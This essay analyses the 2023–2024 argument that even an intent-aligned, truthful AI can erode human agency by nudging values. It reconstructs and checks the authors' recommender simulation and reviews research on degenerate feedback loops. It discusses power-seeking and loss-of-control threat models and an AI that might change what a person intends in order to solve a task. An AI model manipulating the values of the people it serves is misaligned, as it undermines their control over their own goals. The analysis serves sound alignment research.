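# Whether an AI that knows human values perfectly and has no instrumental goals can still narrow human choices

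## The claim and what it means to lose an option

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. Most of its warnings are about systems that misunderstand what their users want, pursue some other goal, or deceive them. In 2023, Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argued that a system with none of these faults can still do harm. Even if an AI represented a person's values and intentions exactly, told the truth and sought no power, its advice could still leave that person with fewer and fewer choices, because advice changes what people value.

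The evidence is a small simulation. A human-like agent picks among four actions while an AI recommends one of them and slightly raises its value, and the agent ends up choosing the same action nearly every time. The conclusion is much broader than this result. It is that people may lose control over their future, individually and as societies. Getting from the simulation to that conclusion takes several steps, and the meaning of "fewer choices" changes along the way.

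### Terms from reinforcement learning

The argument uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to high reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. The agent's policy sets the probability of each action in each situation. The standard mathematical description of the agent's problem is a Markov decision process, which specifies the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. A myopic agent maximises only the next reward.

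Suppose a person is choosing whether to spend the evening cooking, reading, walking or ringing a friend. In the simplest model, they keep an estimate V of how rewarding each activity will be. After each evening, they update the estimate for the activity they chose by the rule V ← V + α(r − V), where r is the reward received and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If V for cooking was 10, the reward was 12 and α is 0.1, V rises to 10.2. This is the simplest case of temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that the simulated agents use. "Value" in the simulation therefore means a number attached to an action, which is much narrower than what people usually mean by their values.

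An intent-aligned AI aims at what the person intends or would approve of. A perfectly informed AI has an exact representation of the person's current values and intentions. It need not know how its own advice will change them, which is probably harder to learn. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps reach another goal, as most people pursue money.

### From the 2023 preprint to the 2024 position paper

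The claim first appeared in a preprint and in a shorter online summary, which was also an entry in a contest on the prospects of advanced AI held by the funder Open Philanthropy. A year later, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2024) presented a revised version in *Position* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Position* is a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view.

The wording of the abstract changed in important ways. In 2023 the three wrote that preserving people's long-term agency "needs to be" a separate and explicit part of what an AI optimises, but in *Position* they wrote that it "may need to be". The later abstract also specifies that the AIs are truthful, so deception cannot explain any harm. It no longer mentions the simulation, which the 2023 abstract presented as showing how people can lose agency.

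In their 2023 summary, Mitelut and colleagues wrote of a guarantee, and their 2024 introduction is no softer. It says that intent-aligned systems "converge on strategies that optimize for human agency loss", and that they do so by design rather than by accident. By agency loss they mean that people lose the power to choose and control their present and future goals. Their position combines two claims of very different strength. The first is that a perfectly informed AI without instrumental goals can narrow a person's choices, which a single sound example would establish. The second is that intent-aligned AIs in general will do so. Toy examples alone cannot establish this second claim, which also needs an argument about what all such systems have in common.

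The argument for the general claim also changed. In the 2023 summary, the three reasoned that because people want many things at once, an AI that serves many objectives has to make trade-offs, and over time the objectives that are easier to satisfy will crowd out the rest. In 2024 the formal reason became Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it for statistical regularities, which tend "to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control (original wording, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, 2018). The popular version is that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates it with exams. Marks normally go together with knowledge of the subject, but a student with a strong enough incentive to score well may cheat, which raises the mark without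 adding knowledge. Similarly, when an AI optimises a stand-in for the true objective, the true objective improves too at first, but past some point it no longer does.

Goodhart's law does not obviously apply to a perfectly informed AI. It depends on a gap between the measure and the thing measured, and an AI that represents someone's values exactly has no such gap to exploit, at least for their present values. The law applies only if one treats the person's present intentions as the measure. A person's approval is ordinarily decent evidence that their life is going as they would choose, but that evidence weakens once the AI has helped produce the approval, even though the AI reads the approval without error. This is a reconstruction of the argument, but it seems to be the only one that reconciles the appeal to Goodhart's law with the assumption of perfect knowledge.

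### How it differs from the power-seeking argument

The claim contradicts a view that many alignment researchers would have accepted. Everitt (2018) wrote that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, can grow more intelligent without becoming a threat so long as it only strives to help people achieve their own goals. On that view, the danger comes from getting the goals wrong.

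The best-known account of how wrong goals lead to disaster is that sufficiently advanced systems would have instrumental reasons to seek power over their environment, including people, because power is a means to almost any goal. Ghaznavi and Marioriyad (2025) attribute this formulation to Joseph Carlsmith and present it alongside the claim of Mitelut and colleagues in *AI and Human Agency*, slides for a discussion session at a machine-learning conference. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x risk* draws on an analysis by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow to separate the power-seeking argument into two theses. The first is that power is useful for a wide range of possible goals, and the second is that superintelligent agents will in fact pursue whatever is useful in this way. Someone can accept the first thesis and still doubt that a given system would seek power.

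*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimisation, describes the usual path from error to loss of control. In this account, estimation errors and mistakes in specifying the objective open a gap between what the developer intended and what the model learned. Heavy optimisation turns the gap into a Goodhart failure, and instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to call for the same means, turns the failure into loss of control. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew instead consider an AI that understands human values without error and gains no power. The person's values still shift towards whatever the AI recommends, and their choices follow. The three describe power-seeking as potentially useful for solving tasks, and objectionable only where it causes people to lose their agency.

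If the claim is right, some familiar checks would miss the problem. An audit for hidden goals would find none, and an honesty test would find every statement true. Asking users would not help much either, since they would correctly report that the AI recommends what they like.

An AI could change human values as a side effect or on purpose. In the simulation, the change is a side effect, because the AI recommends the best action and the recommendation raises that action's value. Mitelut described a more deliberate kind of change in an online discussion, where he wrote that an aligned AI pushed hard enough to solve a problem that is too hard will eventually find the solution of changing what the human intends. Such an AI changes the person because doing so helps it succeed, which looks a lot like an instrumental goal. The reply he received was that any workable form of intent alignment must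 stop an AI from changing people's intentions on purpose. That reply counts against the deliberate version but doesn't address the side effect, because the AI in the simulation isn't trying to change anyone's values.

### Human intent as an effect

Mitelut and colleagues present the root of the problem in a pair of causal diagrams, which Ghaznavi and Marioriyad also use. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, so a point with no incoming arrow has no cause within the diagram. The first diagram represents the usual approach to safety. One path aligns the AI's goals with human intent, and another blocks deliberate misuse. Human evaluation, the judgement of whether the AI has done well, has no incoming arrows, so the diagram treats it as a fixed standard to which everything else must conform.

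The second diagram adds the missing arrows, which show that social, biological and other factors, including the AI, influence what people intend and how they judge. The arrows now form a loop in which the person's judgement and the AI's behaviour shape each other. In the first diagram, the only way to improve the fit between what the AI does and what the person wants is to change what the AI does. In the second, changing what the person wants can also improve the fit.

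The first diagram is somewhat unfair as a description of the whole field. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024), from the same conference, studies preferences that change and that an AI can influence, and warns that the resulting problems may have no straightforward solution. Still, assuming a fixed human standard is a common simplification, and the diagrams show exactly what it leaves out. They do not show how strong the added arrow is, and a loop with a very weak link may make no practical difference.

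### The premises

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew do not number their premises, but the argument behind the simulation needs four.

1. An AI's recommendation of an option raises, at least a little, the value the person gives to that option.
2. The AI recommends whichever option the person currently values most.
3. The small increases accumulate instead of fading.
4. Nothing in the AI's objective protects the person's other options.

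These premises imply that an option with a slight lead, perhaps by chance, will attract the recommendation, gain value from it, and so attract the next one. The argument needs every premise. If recommendations have no effect on values, recommending the leading option does not increase its lead. If the AI spreads its recommendations evenly, all four options gain value together and none pulls ahead. If the increases fade quickly, the leader's advantage stays small. And if the objective gives enough weight to the other options, the AI will sometimes recommend them.

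The least contentious part of the claim is that recommendations affect values at all. Ghaznavi and Marioriyad point to social media companies' engagement algorithms, which they say already make people more predictable or controllable. The nudge, the amount by which a recommendation raises an option's value, can be tiny. In the simulation, it is far weaker than the random drift in the agent's values.

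Perfect knowledge matters to the second premise because it concentrates the AI's influence on one option. When several options are close in value to a person, an AI that knows the person imperfectly will sometimes recommend the wrong one, and its mistakes spread its nudges across them. A perfectly informed AI recommends the best one every time, however small the difference.

To argue that losses of agency accumulate, the three authors rely largely on the lack of any biological or psychological mechanism they can see that would protect people from such losses. In *Position*, Mitelut and colleagues add that neither the capacity to reason nor people's psychological needs are a sufficient defence. They also distinguish having control from feeling in control. In their view, the feeling evolved as a rough sign of actual control, and it can persist while actual control declines. That explains why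 people might fail to notice a loss, but it doesn't show that losses accumulate. Ordinary experience suggests they may not. For example, people tire of a dish they have eaten every night for a month.

The premise about the AI's objective draws on an older observation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Ghaznavi and Marioriyad quote. When a system optimises many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of these neglected variables, they may strongly dislike the result. Here the neglected variable is the person's range of options.

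A reader of the 2023 summary objected that the claim cannot be right for an AI with complete knowledge of human values, because people value having several good options, and the AI would know this and act on it. The reply from Mitelut's side was that representing a value is not the same as protecting it. An intent-aligned AI may well include the preservation of agency in its model of what people want, but it gives that value no priority and will trade it against others under pressure. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the premise from an objective that omits the value of having options to one that lets other values outweigh it. How far the AI narrows people's choices then depends on how much weight they give to keeping their options, and on whether the AI's advice can change that weight.

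### Available, offered and chosen options

A person's option set is the collection of actions or goals open to them, and there are at least three ways to define it. Available options are what the person could do if they tried. Offered options are what the AI suggests to them. Chosen options are what they pick, and how often. Someone whose assistant suggests only cooking each evening has one offered option but may still have four available ones. Someone who cooks every evening because they have come to love it has one chosen option, whatever the assistant offers.

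Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew move between these senses. In the simulation they track which action the agent is likely to choose, which concerns only chosen options. But they describe the outcome as one in which all but one choice disappears, and that sounds like a loss of available options. One of their illustrations does depict such a loss. A mouse lives in a world of squares that hold food, company, danger and unknown things, and an AI seeks to optimise the mouse's rewards. The AI removes the harmful squares and then others, until the world contains only the minimum that the mouse needs to survive. The mouse can no longer visit the missing squares even if it tries, whereas the simulated agent could return to any of its four actions at the next step.

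A count of the options a person chooses should give less weight to one they pick once a year than to one they pick daily. The effective number of options does this. It is the number of equally popular options that would produce the same spread of choices. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of choices that go to each option, their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread, is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective number is the exponential of H. Four options with 25 per cent each give exactly 4. Shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent give an entropy of about 0.17 and an effective number of about 1.2.

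The following made-up cases show how the three senses come apart.

| Case | Available | Offered | Share of evenings (%) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 4.0 |
| The person develops a strong taste for cooking | 4 | 4 | 97 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.2 |
| The assistant suggests only cooking, and the person often goes along | 4 | 1 | 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 2.6 |
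| The friend can no longer be reached | 3 | 3 | 33 / 33 / 33 / 0 | 3.0 |

The person with the lowest effective number can still do all four things, while the person who has permanently lost an option scores 3.0. The effective number can therefore fall while every option remains available, so a fall in the simulation does not show that anyone has become unable to do anything. Unused options become unavailable only through some further process, such as a skill fading without practice or a shop closing for lack of customers.

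The measure has other limits. It depends on what counts as one option, since splitting "read" into novels and newspapers can raise the number without any change in behaviour. It also depends on the period, because on any single evening the number is 1. The number can differ between individuals and groups. If a quarter of the population only cooks, a quarter only reads, and so on, each person has an effective number of 1 and the population has 4. Finally, the measure doesn't distinguish between causes. A person who tried four activities and settled on the one that suited them best may have the same shares as a person whom an assistant steered to that activity.

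A simple calculation shows how the assistant could reduce the effective number of activities. Suppose all four activities start with a value of 10, except cooking, which a pleasant evening has raised to 10.1. Suppose also that each extra point of value multiplies the odds of choosing an activity by about 2.7, a common assumption in reinforcement learning. The assistant recommends cooking because it has the highest value, and each recommendation adds 0.1 to that value. After ten evenings, cooking takes half of all choices and the effective number is 3.5. After twenty, the effective number is 2.4. After fifty, cooking has a value of 15.1 and takes 98 per cent of choices, and the effective number is about 1.1. If the pleasant evening had been spent walking, walking would have come to dominate instead. By the person's current values, things have gone well, because the activity that fills the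 evenings is worth about 50 per cent more than any activity was at the start. The calculation assumes that nothing pulls values back down.

### What a judge of the claim has to settle

The claim divides into questions that are best taken in order, because the answer to each affects how much the later ones matter.

1. Does the simulation show what Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew take it to show? The narrowing has to come from the AI's influence, and not from some other feature of the set-up.
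2. Do human values behave like the simulated ones? They may move further in the direction of a push, or they may drift back to where they were.
3. Does the AI's objective allow the narrowing, or even reward it? If it rewards a change in the person's values, the assumption that the AI has no instrumental goals comes into doubt.
4. Has anyone observed the effect in systems that people use, and in which sense of losing an option?
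5. Is the narrowing a harm to a person who still has every option available and is content with the one they choose?
6. Could it become catastrophic, which would require that it spread across many people and resist correction?
7. What would prevent it, and at what cost to the usefulness of the advice?

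## Reproducing the simulation behind the claim

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew built their simulation in stages. They start with a person who picks at random among four actions whose rewards follow fixed odds. Next they let the values of the actions drift, and then they add the AI. In a variant, the AI knows only the values the person started with. Choices narrow towards one action in the runs with an AI and stay spread out in the run without one, and this comparison is the evidence that the AI causes the narrowing. Much of the simulation is simple enough to check by hand. Doing so supports the direction of the effect but does not explain its size.

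### Four actions with the same average reward

The person has four actions, which offer a small certain reward, a large but very unlikely one, and two in between. They pick at random for 10,000 steps, so they try each action about 2,500 times. An observer estimates the value of each action by temporal-difference learning, with a learning rate of 0.1. The last column of the table gives the share of steps at which each action had the highest estimate. The standard deviation measures how far rewards typically differ from their average.

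| Reward | Chance of reward | Average reward | Standard deviation | Ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 1.7 | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 3.0 | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 18% |

Every action gives an average reward of 1, so every policy the person could follow is optimal in the long run. The observer still ranks the actions unequally because of the learning rule.

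With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule V ← V + 0.1(r − V) keeps nine tenths of the old estimate and adds a tenth of the latest reward. The latest reward therefore has a weight of 10 per cent, the one before it 9 per cent, and each earlier one 0.9 times the weight of the next. The last 22 rewards from an action carry about 90 per cent of the weight. This lets the estimate follow values that change, but it also means that the estimate never settles if the rewards vary. The estimate stays at 1 for the action whose reward is always 1, but for the other three it keeps fluctuating around 1, most widely for the action with the most variable rewards.

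When the action that pays 100 pays out, its estimate rises to at least 10. Each later try without a payout cuts the estimate by a tenth, and after 22 such tries it is below 1. The estimate is therefore above 1 only if at least one of the last 22 tries paid out, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99²², or about 20 per cent. Sometimes another action has a higher estimate, which brings the expected share down to about the 18 per cent that Mitelut and colleagues report.

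The certain action can come top only when the other three estimates are all below 1. By a rough calculation, the estimates for the actions paying 4, 10 and 100 are below 1 about 52, 56 and 80 per cent of the time. The product is 23 per cent, which again agrees with the reported figure. The two middle actions account for the rest. Their estimates are above 1 much more often than the estimate for the rarest reward, and unlike the certain action, they can come top even when another estimate is above 1.

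The reported shares are thus what the learning rule should produce, but they are not very precise. The action that can yield 100 does so only about 25 times in 2,500 tries, give or take 5, so repeating the run could easily shift its share by a few points.

This run has no AI and the person has no preferences, so unequal rankings alone are not evidence of influence. The inequality is also slight. If the person's choices had the same shares as the observer's rankings, the effective number of options would be 3.9 out of 4.

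The result would be very different if the person acted on the rankings. Suppose that all four estimates start at 1 and the person always picks the action with the highest estimate. When the estimate for a risky action falls below 1, the person stops choosing it, because the estimate for the certain action is still 1. They get no more rewards from the risky action, so its estimate stays below 1. Eventually this happens to all three risky actions, and the person takes the certain reward from then on. The effective number of options falls to 1 with no AI involved, no change in the rewards each action gives, and no loss of average reward. The way a person turns values into choices can therefore narrow their options completely by itself.

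An AI that relied on these estimates would keep identifying a best action, even though the true averages of all four are tied. The later runs assume that the AI represents the person's values exactly, so any lead it responds to is real and must have come from drift or earlier nudges.

### Adding drift and then an AI

The next run still has no AI, but each action's value now moves up or down by a small random amount at each step, to represent gradual changes in a person's circumstances and tastes. The person's choices stay spread over the four actions.

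Mitelut and colleagues then add the AI. At each step it works out which of the four actions is best for the person and suggests it, and the value of the suggested action rises by 1/200 of the random influence. Over a single episode of 10,000 steps, the person becomes more and more likely to choose one action. Its value climbs, and in the end all the reward comes from it. Over 100 episodes, most of the reward again comes from one action, and the average total reward is much larger than without the AI.

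If the four actions are interchangeable, each should win about 25 of the 100 episodes, and averaging the reward action by action would give each about a quarter of the total. One action can supply most of the average reward only if the actions are ranked by their share within each episode before averaging, or if the same action wins far more often than chance would predict. In the second case, something in the set-up favours that action, and the AI is amplifying an advantage that did not come from its advice.

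The rise in total reward follows almost directly from how the model works. Each nudge adds value to an action, nothing takes the same amount away elsewhere, and the person increasingly chooses the action that has received the most added value. The increase is therefore not evidence that the AI gave good advice. The nudge changes the value of an action in the world, and the equations are the same however that change comes about. An assistant might make cooking more rewarding by finding better recipes, or it might make the person fonder of cooking that is no better than before. Only the second changes the person's values, and the argument about human intent depends on that change.

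The AI chooses only which action to recommend, and a rule in the model then adds the nudge to the person's values. In this set-up, an AI could avoid influencing those values only by recommending nothing or by spreading its recommendations around, and it could not increase its influence if it wanted to. The run can therefore show narrowing as a side effect, but not whether an AI would pursue it as a strategy. The AI also easily meets the condition of having no instrumental goals, because it only finds the largest of four numbers and makes no plans in which such a goal could appear.

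For the same reason, intelligence plays no part in the result. Mitelut and colleagues call the simulated adviser "AGI-like", but the mechanism isn't specific to advanced AI. A bestseller list that always promotes the current leader would have the same effect if each promotion raised the leader's value by the same amount. A superhuman AI might find larger nudges or recognise small leads sooner, but the runs don't test either possibility.

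All four actions remain available throughout, so the runs measure only which options are chosen. But *Position* formally defines agency preservation using forward-looking evaluations, meaning judgements about what people will be able to pursue later. A record of past choices is at most indirect evidence about that.

### An AI that knows only the starting values

The narrowing might stop if the AI could not respond to the changes it causes. Other researchers had proposed a similar approach for content recommenders that polarise their users. They suggested keeping the system's initial model of the user unchanged, so that it serves the person as they were before it influenced them.

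Mitelut and colleagues also ran the simulation with an AI that never updates its knowledge of the action values or rewards. They describe the results as similar. A single action still came to dominate, though the narrowing was weaker than with an up-to-date AI.

An AI with fixed knowledge keeps nudging the person towards the action that was best at the start, even after drift has made another one better. Its inability to switch weakens the narrowing effect. But the nudges still all favour the same action, and little else is needed for choices to narrow. Freezing the AI's knowledge removes the feedback from the person to the AI, but the AI still influences the person.

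### How small the nudge really is

Mitelut and colleagues describe the nudges as having "much less force than random drift". This is true for a single step but misleading over a whole episode, because steady pushes accumulate faster than random drift. With 100 times as many steps, pushes in the same direction add up to 100 times the total. Random changes partly cancel each other, so their typical total grows only 10-fold, with the square root of the number of steps.

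The following arithmetic is an independent check, not taken from Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew. Suppose the random change at each step is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s and s. The standard deviation is then s/√3, or about 0.58s, for one change and s√(n/3) for the total after n steps. The difference between two options that drift independently has a standard deviation √2 times as large. A nudge of s/200 that always goes to the same option adds up to ns/200 after n steps.

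| Steps | Total push to one option | Random spread of one option | Random spread of the gap between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5s | 5.8s | 8.2s |
| 1,000 | 5s | 18s | 26s |
| 10,000 | 50s | 58s | 82s |
| 100,000 | 500s | 183s | 258s |

By the end of a 10,000-step episode, a push that looked negligible has grown nearly as large as the drift in a single option. It equals that drift after about 13,300 steps, and it equals the spread of the gap between two options after about 26,700. A smaller push would delay this but not prevent it, and halving the push makes the wait four times as long.

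These figures depend on which quantities the 1/200 ratio compares. If it compares the nudge with the average size of a random change, s/2, the push totals only 25s after 10,000 steps. That would still be far from negligible, but clearly smaller than the drift.

They also depend on what a step represents. 10,000 steps take about 27 years if each is an evening, as in the cooking example, but 100 days if each is a short video and a person watches 100 a day. The same nudge could matter a great deal for one kind of recommendation and hardly at all for another. This assumes that gains in a value persist, and values that return to a baseline would behave quite differently.

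### How much of the narrowing the AI causes

Values also drift apart without an AI, but more slowly. Measuring the AI's effect therefore requires comparing how far apart they end up with and without it. Four options are hard to work through by hand, but two are manageable and enough to show the pattern.

Take two options that start level, and let a be the total push divided by the random spread of the gap. After 10,000 steps, a is 50/82, or about 0.61. Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and Φ for the share of the distribution that lies below a given point. If one treats the many small changes as a continuous motion, the average size of the gap, as a multiple of its random spread, is:

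- √(2/π), or 0.80, without an AI
- a(2Φ(a) − 1) + 2φ(a), or 0.94, with an AI that always recommends the same option
- aΦ(a) + φ(a) + (2Φ(a) − 1)/(2a), or 1.15, with an AI that always recommends the current leader

Multiplying by the spread of 82s gives the average gaps below. Without an AI, the average gap grows with the square root of time, so we can calculate how long drift alone would take to produce each gap.

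| Two options, 10,000 steps | Average gap | Steps that drift alone would need |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65s | 10,000 |
| AI recommends at random | 65s | 10,000 |
| AI knows only the starting values | 77s | 14,000 |
| AI knows the current values | 94s | 21,000 |

The order matches the simulation. An AI with up-to-date knowledge produces the largest gap between the options, and fixing its knowledge at the start reduces the effect without removing it. In about 27 per cent of runs with fixed knowledge, the option that the AI never recommends is still ahead at the end, because drift has outweighed 10,000 nudges. An AI with up-to-date knowledge switches its recommendation to whichever option is ahead, so it does not keep nudging against the drift.

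The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the simulation. In this simplified version, the AI widens the average gap by less than half, and drift alone would produce the same gap in about twice the time. Yet Mitelut and colleagues report a qualitative difference, with choices spread over the actions in one case and concentrated on a single action in the other.

Turning the gap into choices does not resolve this, because the outcome under the choice rule from the cooking example depends on how large s is in points. The next table shows the share of choices that goes to the leading option when the gap is average.

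| Largest random change per step | No AI | AI knows only the starting values | AI knows the current values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 points | 53% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.02 points | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| 0.2 points | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

When the random changes are tiny, choices stay almost even with or without an AI. When they are large, one option takes over in every case. At intermediate sizes, the AI makes a visible but moderate difference. No row has an even spread without the AI and a near-total takeover with it. The exact figures would change with four options, but the pattern across sizes would not. You can't tell from the ratio of 1/200 which row a simulation is in.

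### The details that decide the result

Something beyond a small, steady addition therefore probably contributes to the sharp contrast. In their short description of the runs, Mitelut and colleagues state the ratio of 1/200 but not the choice rule, the value scale or whether the nudge compounds, so anyone repeating the simulation would have to decide all three.

The choice rule determines how strongly a person responds to a difference in value. A person who always takes the best option will stay with one for long periods even if the options' values only drift randomly. With two options and no AI, the option that leads for longer is ahead for 82 per cent of the steps on average, because random walks change places less often than most people expect. A person who chooses in proportion to value would respond much less to the same gap. A rule with some deliberate exploration would keep every option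 in use however large the gap became.

The value scale matters because the effect of a random change depends on its size relative to the differences that affect choice. In the first run, rewards average 1 and single rewards can reach 100. A random change of 0.1 per step is modest compared with the rarest reward but large compared with the averages. Over 10,000 steps, it would produce a spread of 5.8, almost six times the average reward.

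Compounding matters most over long runs. The total grows linearly if each nudge adds a fixed amount, but exponentially if each nudge adds a percentage of the current value. Over 10,000 steps, an increase of 0.005 per cent per step multiplies a value by 1.65, whereas an increase of 0.05 per cent multiplies it by 148. If the nudges compound while the random changes are simply added, the AI can overwhelm the drift even though each nudge starts at 1/200 the size of a random change. Compounding would also make the result much more sensitive to the nudge rate, since a tenfold change can turn a moderate advantage into complete dominance.

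Another possibility is that the random changes do not build up as the nudges do. A ceiling and a floor on values would limit how far drift alone can separate the options. If the randomness were fresh at each step and left no trace, it would never exceed s, while a steady push of s/200 per step would add up to s after 200 steps and 50s after 10,000. Choices would then stay spread without an AI and collapse with one, much as Mitelut and colleagues report. But this would change what the comparison with random drift shows, because only the AI's effects would last in the model.

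### Control runs that would isolate the cause

The run without an AI already provides one comparison, but both runs should use the same sequence of random changes so that the nudge is the only difference between them. Single runs vary a great deal. In the two-option calculation, the final gap is smaller than 20s in about one run in five without an AI and about one in eleven with an AI that follows the leader. A pair of unrelated runs could easily exaggerate or hide the AI's effect, and measuring it would take many matched pairs.

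A second control is a recommender that gives the usual nudge to a random action at each step. Over an episode, it adds as much total value as the original AI but spreads it evenly across the actions. If choices still collapsed, the cause would be the drift or the choice rule. If they stayed spread out, that would confirm that the narrowing depends on which actions are nudged. The control would also help explain the rise in reward, because it separates the benefit of adding value to the actions from the benefit of adding it where the person is most likely to collect it.

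A longer run without the AI would test whether choices eventually narrow anyway. The two-option calculation suggests that about 21,000 steps of drift are equivalent to 10,000 steps with an up-to-date AI, so 50,000 or 100,000 steps should be ample. If one action came to dominate in that run too, the AI would be speeding up narrowing that happens in the model without it. If choices stayed spread out however long the run continued, the AI would be causing narrowing that would not otherwise happen, and the original interpretation would be much stronger.

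The role of knowledge needs a separate test, in which the AI picks one action at the start without looking at its value and recommends it at every step. When the options start almost level, this AI should narrow choices about as much as one that knows the starting values, because both recommend a single action for the whole episode. The difference between either and the up-to-date AI would then measure the effect of perfect information. In the two-option version, recommending one action throughout is alone enough to widen the average gap from 65s to 77s, and knowing which option is ahead widens it by a further 17s.

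## Checking how people's values respond to recommendations

In the calculations so far, every nudge lasts. But people get bored, forget and return to old habits, and any of these could undo a nudge before the next one arrives. The simulation does not test whether small increases accumulate in real people.

### When an interest runs away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out conditions under which recommendations push a person's interests to extremes. In their model, the number μₜ(a) is the user's interest in item a at step t, positive if they like the item and negative if they dislike it. At each step the recommender shows a few items, the user clicks on some of them, and the interest in the items shown may change. The distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ measures how far the interests have moved from where they started. It is the square root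 of the sum of the squared changes over all items. Jiang and colleagues define two degrees of degeneracy:

- Weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞ with probability 1. The interests will at some time exceed any given distance, but they may come back in between.
- Strong degeneracy: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞ with probability 1. The interests go beyond any given distance and eventually stay beyond it.

Both main theorems concern a single item that the recommender shows repeatedly. The change in interest at each showing is partly random. When the current interest is μ, F(μ, x) is the probability that the change is at most x, and f̄(μ) is the average change.

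The first theorem gives weak degeneracy if F is continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ and there is a threshold μ° such that F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ° and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ°. This means that when the interest is above the threshold it always has some chance of rising, and when it is below the threshold it always has some chance of falling. The proof uses the fact that, within any range from −B to B, the interest has a fixed chance, perhaps tiny, of taking enough outward steps in a row to leave the range, so it eventually leaves if given unlimited attempts.

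The second theorem gives strong degeneracy under two further conditions. First, no single change in interest may exceed some limit c. Second, for some ε > 0, the average change f̄(μ) must be above ε when the interest μ is large enough and below −ε when μ is far enough below zero. The interest then goes to +∞ or −∞ with probability 1.

Weak degeneracy does not reliably indicate a problem. Suppose an interest moves 1 per cent of the way back to zero at every step, but also changes randomly by amounts that follow a bell curve. It spends almost all its time near zero. It is still weakly degenerate under the first theorem, because a bell curve allows changes of any size, so over an unlimited time the interest will pass every limit and come back. Strong degeneracy has much stricter conditions: the average push must be outwards, and it must not fade as the interest becomes extreme. If boredom reverses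 the push at high levels of interest, the second theorem no longer applies.

Jiang and colleagues show that their results for unbounded interests carry over to interests on a bounded scale, where degeneracy means getting ever closer to one end.

### The sign of one number

In the simplest version of the model, each showing changes an interest from μ to (1 + k)μ + b. The constant b is a fixed gain or loss, and k makes the change depend on how strong the interest already is. If b = 0 and the interest starts at 1, it is (1 + k)ⁿ after n showings.

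| k | Interest after 500 showings |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 |
| 0.005 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −0.005 | 0.08 |
| −0.01 | 0.007 |

Halving a positive k makes the final interest 12 times smaller, but it only delays the growth. When k is between −1 and 0, the interest instead moves smoothly towards a resting point of −b/k, which is zero here. Between −2 and −1, it overshoots that point on alternate sides but still settles there. Below −2, the swings keep widening, which is weak degeneracy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the user's own dynamics determine whether interests degenerate, and that the recommender can only speed up or slow down the process.

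If k is exactly 0, the interest grows linearly, gaining b at every showing. Jiang and colleagues set this case aside as having probability zero. But the simulation behind the claim has k = 0 if each nudge adds a fixed amount, which puts it on the boundary between values that run away and values that settle. To make no visible difference in a run of 10,000 steps, a nonzero k would have to be well below 0.0001 in size.

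### Exact knowledge and the fastest-growing option

Jiang and colleagues call a recommender that knows the user's current interests exactly an oracle. They argue that a greedy oracle, which always shows the items that currently interest the user most, leads to the quickest degeneration. The user is most likely to click on these items, and the clicks raise the user's interest in them further, so the same items rank highest again.

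The argument needs the "surfacing assumption", which states that after some time, the items in which a user's interest grows without limit rank highest, in order of how fast that interest grows. This can easily fail. Suppose a user's interest in cooking videos starts at 2 and grows by 0.5 per cent per showing, while their interest in walking videos starts at 1 and would grow by 1 per cent. If the recommender showed both equally often, walking would overtake cooking after about 140 showings of each. But a greedy oracle that shows one video at a time never shows walking, so the user's interest in it never gets the chance to grow.

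An AI that knows someone's present values perfectly can still miss the quickest way to narrow them, because to find that way it would also need to know how its recommendations will change the person.

Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders in a simulation with 100 items. Each recommender showed five items at each of 5,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 runs. The interest in each item, μ, started between −1 and 1. The probability of a click was 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so an interest of 0 gave a 50 per cent chance of a click. Each item had its own δ between −0.01 and 0.01. A click changed the interest in the item by δ, and the lack of a click changed it by −δ. The table lists the recommenders from fastest to slowest degeneration.

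| Recommender | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | The items with the highest δ |
| Oracle | The items with the highest current interest |
| Thompson sampling | The items that come top in a random draw from what it has learned about clicks |
| Upper confidence bound | Items it has not yet shown, then those with the highest optimistic estimates |
| Random | Any five items, with equal chances |

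With every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. The random recommender also drove interests to extremes, but much more slowly.

About half of the items in this simulation have a negative δ, and interest in them does not reinforce itself. If p is the probability of a click, interest changes by δ(2p − 1) on average each time an item is shown. When δ is positive, liked items become more liked and disliked items more disliked. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest and a missing click raises it, so interest moves back towards zero on average, as it does for things a person tires of. Jiang and colleagues state that, by their second theorem, interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity, but the theorem does not cover items with a negative δ.

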